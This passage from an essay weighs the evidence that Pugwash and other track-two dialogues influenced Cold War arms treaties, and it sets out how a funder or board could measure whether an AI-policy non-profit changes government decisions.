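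Pugwash was also not the only private channel. Kraft and Sachse point to research on Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty. Karnofsky reports that people closely involved in the negotiations credited Pugwash directly, so it may well have contributed. But public fear, Cousins and official diplomacy also pushed governments towards a treaty, and nobody has shown that the treaty depended on Pugwash.

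### Did it change Soviet policy on missile defence?

The case for influence on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is stronger. The treaty limited each country to two systems for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles, one around its capital and one around a missile base. American scientists had argued that such defences were dangerous because a rival would build more missiles to overwhelm them. They also argued that in a crisis each country would be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then only have to stop a weakened retaliation.

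Evangelista argues that American scientists came to this view, they persuaded Soviet scientists at Pugwash and related meetings, the Soviet scientists told their leaders, and the leaders agreed to limits. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Rani checks each of these four steps, mainly against the evidence in Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*.

The evidence is strongest that the meetings persuaded the scientists. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. Two Americans who met him before and after thought those meetings had changed his mind. When the conferences began, scientists from the two countries had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy, so he probably would not have heard the argument in person elsewhere.

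There is less evidence that the scientists passed the argument on. They had connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to other senior figures. Soviet leaders noticed when a scientist and a military official in their delegation disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference. But Rani found very little evidence that any scientist put the case directly to a leader. Soviet secrecy may explain why there is so little.

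The last step is the most doubtful. Soviet officials used the Americans' argument in public and in private, but this evidence has the same weakness as a citation in an official text. They could have heard the argument from American officials, or repeated it to please them. Soviet leaders also wanted an arms control agreement, and they may have concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up little. Rani thinks this explanation and Evangelista's are about equally likely. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, which suggests people could support it without accepting the scientists' reasoning.

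Rani still counts the treaty as a "big win" for track two, and one reader asked how that fits with the even odds. A funder could reply that even a modest chance of having helped secure a major treaty would be well worth the price. But Rani chose the case because it was plausibly one of track two's greatest successes, so it indicates how much a dialogue can achieve at best and gives little evidence of what a typical one achieves.

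It is also unclear which meetings had an effect. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, is confident that the scientists changed Moscow's position, but argues that the big conferences had limits and that the scientists needed a smaller group for their expertise to have influence. The founders of that group first proposed it at the Moscow conference, and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 to 1975. A funder who copied only the conferences might therefore leave out the meetings that influenced Moscow.

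### What later historians doubt

Later historians are more cautious than Evangelista and Kubbig. They doubt that anyone can show how much Pugwash mattered, though they do not claim it failed. Kraft and Sachse ask whether influence includes a friendship, or an off-the-record remark that someone later repeats to a minister. They suggest looking at other signs of importance, such as how long Pugwash has lasted. Longevity may suit a historian, but it is a poor test for a funder, since people can keep attending meetings they enjoy even if the meetings change nothing.

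A channel can also have effects its organisers don't want. Gordon Barrett, a historian of Chinese science, argues that China used its Pugwash delegates to hide its nuclear ambitions until it tested a bomb in 1964. Krige replies that Barrett has no evidence that the other participants were fooled. Judging Pugwash's influence means considering whether it spread false reassurance as well as good ideas.

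Evangelista warns against applying the Soviet case directly to China. Unofficial contact between Americans and Soviets was rare, whereas Americans and Chinese have many other ways to meet. A dozen track-two dialogues on AI are already running, so an idea that doesn't come up in one may reach officials through another. This makes it harder to show that any single dialogue made a difference.

### A procedure for a funder or board

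Much of the uncertainty about Pugwash comes from trying to reconstruct decisions long after they were made. A funder or board can collect better evidence if it starts before the first meeting. Suppose a non-profit wants the British government to make developers report serious AI incidents within 72 hours.

1. **Record the request and a forecast.** The non-profit writes down the rule it wants, who decides and by what date. It then estimates the chance of success with and without its work. Someone outside the organisation should make the second estimate as well, because staff have a reason to set it low.
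2. **Seal and date the memo.** The non-profit gives a copy to a lawyer, or publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that anyone can recompute later to check that nobody has changed the text. It has to do this for every memo. Otherwise it could seal 50 and open only the one that came true.
3. **Interview the official later.** Someone other than the adviser asks her where the 72-hour rule came from, before mentioning the non-profit. The interviewer then asks what she would have written without the memo and, if possible, speaks separately to a colleague. She may be polite to a helpful adviser or want the credit herself, so dated drafts are better evidence than her memory.
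4. **Look for rival explanations.** The board pays someone to argue that the non-profit made no difference. This person checks who else asked for the rule, whether another country already had it, and whether it was in the draft before the memo arrived.
5. **Set a point at which to stop.** The board might decide at the outset to end the project after 18 months if no draft, budget or official position has changed.

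The forecasts become more useful as they accumulate. If an outsider gives each of 20 requests a 10 per cent chance of succeeding without the non-profit, about two should succeed anyway. Six or more would do so only about 1 per cent of the time, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for that result. This assumes that the outsider's estimates are right and that the requests are unrelated. They would be related if, for example, a new minister could grant several at once.

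Deciding when to end a dialogue is difficult. Pugwash first met in 1957, six years before the test ban and 15 before the missile-defence treaty, so a board that demanded a treaty within two years would have closed it. The board could have looked for earlier signs, such as whether any participant had changed his mind about a specific question, whether he had told an official, and whether the official had asked for more. A board can set a deadline for each of these signs and still allow years for an agreement.

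### Signs of failure

The most deceptive sign of failure is growing access without any effect on decisions, because it looks like success. Suppose an adviser meets officials four times in her first year, 12 times in her second and 30 times in her third, but nobody can name a decision that changed. The officials may keep meeting her because they like her, or because it lets them tell critics that they consult a safety organisation.

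Other signs are easier to recognise:

- The organisation's requests shrink until officials would have granted them anyway.
- Officials ask it for public endorsements more often than for advice.
- Staff cannot remember when they last told an official something unwelcome.
- Each report to the funder describes better relationships and promises results next year.
- Failed requests disappear from the organisation's records.

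None of these proves failure, because an adviser's main achievement may be preventing a bad decision. If she talks a ministry out of deleting a testing requirement, the published text will not change. She can still record beforehand how likely she thinks the deletion is. If she mentions the threat only after it has passed, the board cannot tell whether it was real.
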